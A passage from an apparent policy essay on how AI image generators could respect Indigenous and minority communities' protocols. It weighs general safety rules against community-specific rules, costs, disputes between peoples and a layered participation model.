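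Fame also affected how fast Google reacted. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the failure was "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). A people of 3,000 with a complaint about body paint could not expect the chief executive to write to staff about it. Even with Pichai's involvement, pictures of people came back only about six months later, when Google announced a new image model, Imagen 3, in *New in Gemini*. Paying English-language users got access first, according to Quartz.

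### The two approaches on the same tests

| Test | General rules | Community protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Harms caught | Insults, sexual content and other harms with a category | Misused designs, broken customs and other harms that outsiders miss |
| Wrongful refusals | One bad setting can affect every user | Few if the protocol is narrow, many if it is broad |
| Coverage of small groups | All of them, but thinly | Only those that have supplied a protocol |
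| Cost | Low for each group | Months of work for each group |
| Predictability for users | One policy to read | Depends on who is in the picture |
| Resistance to capture | Weak against the company and powerful governments | Weak against a group's own leaders |
| Speed of correction | Fast for famous errors | Fast if the developer has promised to answer |

The best argument for general rules is that they cover people who can't be consulted. A ban on dehumanising pictures protects the Sentinelese without anyone having to contact them. General rules also protect individuals against their own group. If a community's leaders wanted pictures that ridiculed a woman who had criticised them, a general rule against harassment would still apply, while a protocol written by those leaders would not help her.

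General rules still reflect somebody's standards. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected safety ratings of generated images from different demographic groups, found that Black raters agreed especially closely with policy-based judgments about bias. Latinx raters disagreed more over explicit content. So a company's policy may match one group's view of one harm but fit another group or another harm badly. The agreement on bias mildly supports general rules, since the policy-based judgments matched those of people who are often the targets of bias.

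Community protocols handle harms outside the standard categories better than general rules do. The students who worked with Rastogi and colleagues flagged violations of custom that the standard list of harms did not cover, and Microsoft's Community Scorers removed at least half of the poor pictures that an untrained filter let through. Developers would still need general rules for extreme harms.

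General rules and community protocols can both be captured. A government or pressure group that wants to change a general rule has to win over one company, and if it succeeds, the change affects how everyone is depicted. A faction may need only three committee votes to rewrite a protocol, but it can distort the depiction of only one people.

### The cost of 5,000 protocols

Indigenous peoples represent 5,000 different cultures, according to the United Nations' *We need indigenous communities for a better world*. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the researchers found that a scorer's performance levelled off at around 300 ratings. The scorer for a community that supplied fewer was unreliable. One scorer per culture would therefore require:

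5,000 × 300 = 1,500,000 ratings

At a minute each, that is 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people working full-time for a year. Training each scorer took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so 5,000 scorers would need about 12,000 hours of computing. A large AI company could easily supply both the labor and the computing.

Most of the work comes before the ratings. The lead for the blind organisation in Kenya began with a workshop for 16 people with impaired vision, then visited urban and rural schools and consulted more than 50 members. Without that work, the 300 ratings would have been one person's opinions. Suppose each lead works three days a week for three months, or about 39 days:

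5,000 × 39 = 195,000 days

That is nearly 900 working years. At an assumed $300 a day, it would cost $58.5 million, not including the developer's own staff. The biggest companies could afford this, but a small developer could not, and neither could many of the communities if nobody paid them.

The sum may also be too low. A culture can contain dozens of clans with separate designs, and the UN's figure leaves out castes, most religious communities and disabled people. Each new image model makes different mistakes, so the ratings would gradually go out of date. But many peoples would not want a scorer. A clan that wants three designs left alone needs a short list and someone at the company to read it. Scale is therefore a strong objection to building a scorer for everyone, but a fairly weak objection to honouring short lists of restrictions.

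A less obvious problem of scale arises when a user types "an Indigenous elder" and names no people. Suppose the developer checks the picture against ten communities' scorers and shows it only if all ten approve. Microsoft's scorers kept 69–90% of the good pictures. If all ten matched the best of them and made their mistakes independently, the share of good pictures to get through would be:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

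About two-thirds of the good pictures would disappear, and at 69%, only one in 40 would remain. Real scorers would probably share some mistakes, which would reduce the loss. The developer would still do better to find out which people the user means and apply one protocol.

### Refusal as the cheap option

A developer facing all this work may decide to stop depicting a people, since refusing every request that names them takes an afternoon to set up, while a consultation takes months. Google did something similar on a larger scale in 2024, when it stopped generating images of people because it could not depict them correctly. Customers noticed, which gave Google a strong reason to restore the feature. A developer that quietly stopped depicting the Ewe would have less reason to reverse the decision, because hardly any customers would notice.

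If a developer refused requests to depict the Ewe, they might notice, and they would be left with pictures from older or less careful models. Protocols can reduce this risk if they list what a community wants people to see as well as what it restricts, as Microsoft's photograph libraries do. A developer could also publish how often it refuses requests for each people, since it would be hard to defend refusing, say, 60% of requests for one group and 2% for its neighbours.

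Anyone can download an image generator with open weights and run it on their own computer. A Community Scorer works on finished pictures and leaves the generator unchanged, so these users can leave the scorer out. They can do the same with a general output filter, so this is no reason to prefer general rules. Removing restricted photographs before training has a more lasting effect because every copy of the model then lacks them, though someone with a few dozen scans can train them back in. Neither checking outputs nor removing photographs will stop a determined person, but both can change what a popular service shows to people who have never thought about the issue, and much of the careless misuse probably starts there.

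### When two peoples claim one design

The Hopi of Arizona carve kachina dolls, which represent their deities. By 1994, five New Mexico factories with Navajo workers were making hundreds of machine-cut dolls a day from Hopi designs, at about a fifth of the price. The Seattle Times' *Hopis Angry Over Doll Replicas* (1994) reported that Hopi officials called this cultural robbery. One candidate for tribal chairman said, "Our spiritual realm is being tampered with."

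An assistant to the Navajo president replied that the workers only wanted to put groceries on the table, and that the Hopi should complain to the non-Native owners of the factories. A former director of the Navajo Tribal Museum added that Navajos had borrowed for centuries. Their loom came from the Pueblo peoples, and many early blanket designs came from the Spanish.

An AI developer could get opposite instructions from two such peoples, both Indigenous and both with elected governments. It can make some progress by separating the claims. The Navajo people who replied in the article talked about jobs and the history of borrowing, and none of them denied that the designs were Hopi. A ban on generated kachinas would not reduce a Navajo doll-maker's income, since AI pictures compete with her work too. The developer could therefore follow the Hopi on sacred figures without taking a side on the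 factories.

That reasoning fails when both peoples hold the design sacred. The Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, have kachinas of their own, so the Hopi could not give permission for every picture that a user calls a kachina. International law offers little help so far. WIPO's *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2025), the draft treaty text from the UN's intellectual property agency, would have countries that share an expression try to cooperate and involve the peoples concerned, but it has no rule for choosing between those peoples. A developer could take a similar approach by recording both claims, asking the two peoples whether they can agree on terms, and generating neither version of a sacred figure until they do.

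### What a floor of rights should override

Some norms would restrict other people's lives. A religious body might ask developers to refuse pictures of members who had left the faith, or of a minority praying near its shrine. Even without such requests, image models can leave out minorities. Rastogi and colleagues report that the prompts "Gods worshipped in India" and "A religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery. A developer that gave the majority's institutions a veto over pictures of worship would turn that bias into policy.

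A workable test is to ask whose practice or material the picture shows. A community has a good claim to restrict pictures of its own ceremonies, designs and secrets, but no comparable claim over pictures of a neighbour's church service or a former member's wedding. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports this limit by requiring people who exercise its rights to respect the rights of everyone else.

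On that basis, a general floor should override a protocol in at least these cases:

- The protocol would keep other peoples, other faiths or dissenters out of pictures altogether.
- It would stop members from showing their own lives, apart from secrets that others entrusted to them.
- It would permit something the general rules ban, such as a sexual picture of a real person who has not agreed to it.
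- It would block criticism of how the community's leaders use their power.

The Cherokee Freedmen would have needed the first of these protections if image generators had existed during their exclusion from citizenship. The Cherokee Nation's government could have asked developers not to depict them as Cherokee, and a developer that followed that protocol without minimum protections would have helped erase them.

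A floor can also be set too high. If it protected "free expression" without further detail, any user who wanted a restricted design could invoke it, and the protocols would have no effect. The floor should protect what people want to say about a community, which seldom requires an exact copy of its secret designs. For example, a film can portray an elder as corrupt while a shirt covers the restricted designs on the elder's body.

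Communities may object that a floor of general rules again lets outsiders' rules override their own, under a better-sounding name. The objection has some merit, because companies would probably write the floor. A short floor would give companies less room for abuse, and they could let representatives of depicted communities vote on its wording.

### Participation in layers

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) suggest where communities could have more power. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. The researchers reviewed ways developers had involved outsiders, such as having them rate outputs, vote on principles and red-team models. Most of these efforts stayed at consultation or inclusion, the lower two of the four levels of participation the researchers used. The higher two were collaboration and ownership.

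They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two causes. The companies that control the models have little incentive to share decisions, and a general-purpose model leaves participants with very abstract questions. For example, a teacher may have no useful opinion on whether a chatbot should value respect above clarity, but she can say a lot about a tutoring program for her own classroom.

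Suresh and colleagues therefore propose three layers, named after parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the general model. Above it is a "subfloor" of shared data, standards and checks for one field, such as health care. Non-profits, unions or local governments would own this layer. The "surface" is a particular product in a particular place, where the people affected can shape it or reject it.

In one of their invented examples, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve a program that transcribes doctors' appointments. A group from a Black community also asks for checks on maternal health. A hospital can then use the improved program without repeating the work, and its patients and staff can still decide against having appointments transcribed by a machine.

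For pictures, an Aboriginal-run body could maintain the subfloor. It might hold language groups' protocols, a set of test prompts and a list of people to contact. If ten developers each dealt separately with 250 language groups, they would need 2,500 agreements. With a shared body, they would need only 260, one for each developer and each group. Each group would still decide about its own material, and the body would pass those decisions on to developers.

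The proposal's weak point is that the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini reach users directly. They own both the foundation and the surface, so they don't need to build on anyone's subfloor unless a law or contract requires it. The proposal is also still only a plan, and its case studies are invented. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that layers can make it unclear who is responsible for harm, that a subfloor with a wide remit could centralise power again, and that the work would fall on people who already have too little time. They also warn that community-controlled infrastructure could help bad actors adapt models for abuse.

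### Four ways to combine the rules

A developer could set minimum rules for all communities and add each community's own rules, with their strength depending on the material. One version of WIPO's draft offers a model. A people would have exclusive rights over expressions that its customary law restricts, including secret and sacred ones, and could prevent their use. For unrestricted expressions, it would have rights to credit, respectful treatment and a fair share of the benefits. Because the people's own law would determine what is restricted, a developer would need to know whom to ask.

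A rival version in the same draft would remove protection from anything widely known outside the community. That would reward whoever leaked a secret design and leave unprotected much of what an image model has learned. Governments have not agreed on either version. Namboodiri (2026), in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, blames developed countries for holding up the negotiations in March 2026. The US patent office (USPTO, 2026) reports that the United States had concerns even about the narrower 2024 treaty on patents. Developers could adopt the stronger version as company policy without waiting for a treaty.

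A public register of protocols would give developers one place to look and help them tell genuine protocols from fakes. Somebody trusted would have to run the register, check who submits each entry, record rival claims and keep the contacts up to date. Entries should give the type of material and the people to contact, but leave out any secret design. A register could also harm peoples who haven't heard of it, because a developer may treat a missing entry as permission. One option in WIPO's draft avoids this by allowing registers without making registration a condition of protection.

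Labels can replace refusals when the main harm is deception. A picture of an invented ritual could carry the words "AI-generated; not a real ceremony", and Gemini's images of senators would have done less damage with a note that no such senators existed. The label has to be true and stay attached when the image is copied. A developer that can't tell an invented pattern from a real one can't honestly label it as invented, and crediting a named people for a pattern that a machine made up would be worse than giving no credit. Labels can't protect secret designs, because a viewer who reads the label has already seen the design.

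Rules could also vary with use. A school might show a public dance that an advertiser could not use without permission, while a private sketch in a community's painting style might need no permission. One version of WIPO's draft has exceptions for teaching, archives and new creative works. Another would rule out exceptions where people reasonably fear irreparable harm to sacred or secret expressions. But users can lie about their purpose, and a classroom picture can end up on a T-shirt. A developer can enforce the difference better through separate products, such as a school service with a contract and an advertising tool that requires proof of permission.

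### The elder request under three systems

A user asks for a video of an Aboriginal elder in ceremonial body paint telling a sacred story. Under general rules alone, the model checks for hatred, sex and violence, finds none and makes the video. The user gets the video within a minute or so, and the developer has a satisfied customer. An Aboriginal user gets the same service without having to prove who she is. But the video harms the language group if it shows real, restricted body paint, and misleads viewers if they believe an invented design is real.

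Suppose one language group has a protocol and the developer follows it. The group allows pictures of its elders in ordinary clothes and one public story with credit, but no ceremonial paint. If the user names that group, he gets a different video from the one he asked for. The group's custodians gain, but the user loses some freedom, as does a young film-maker from the group who has permission to show the paint, because the model can't identify her. Neighbouring groups without a protocol may end up worse off, since a user who can't get one group's paint can ask for theirs.

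A combined system would start with a default for all the groups. The model would leave out ceremonial markings unless the people concerned had released them, and it would use only stories from a collection that communities had opened to the public. It would prompt the user to name the group, label the video as AI-generated and credit the story. A school could use more material through an agreement with the group, and an advertiser would need written permission. The minimum rules would still let a member make a video criticising her elders, but without the restricted markings.

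That default helps groups without a protocol most, and it gives viewers a less misleading video. The user who wanted the full ceremony still can't get it. A group that is happy for everyone to see its paint now has to say so before the model will draw it. The developer pays for the register and the agreements, and a few people in each community spend time keeping the entries correct. The young film-maker can include her paint again if her own organisation vouches for her account, but she then depends on its officers, who may not like her film.
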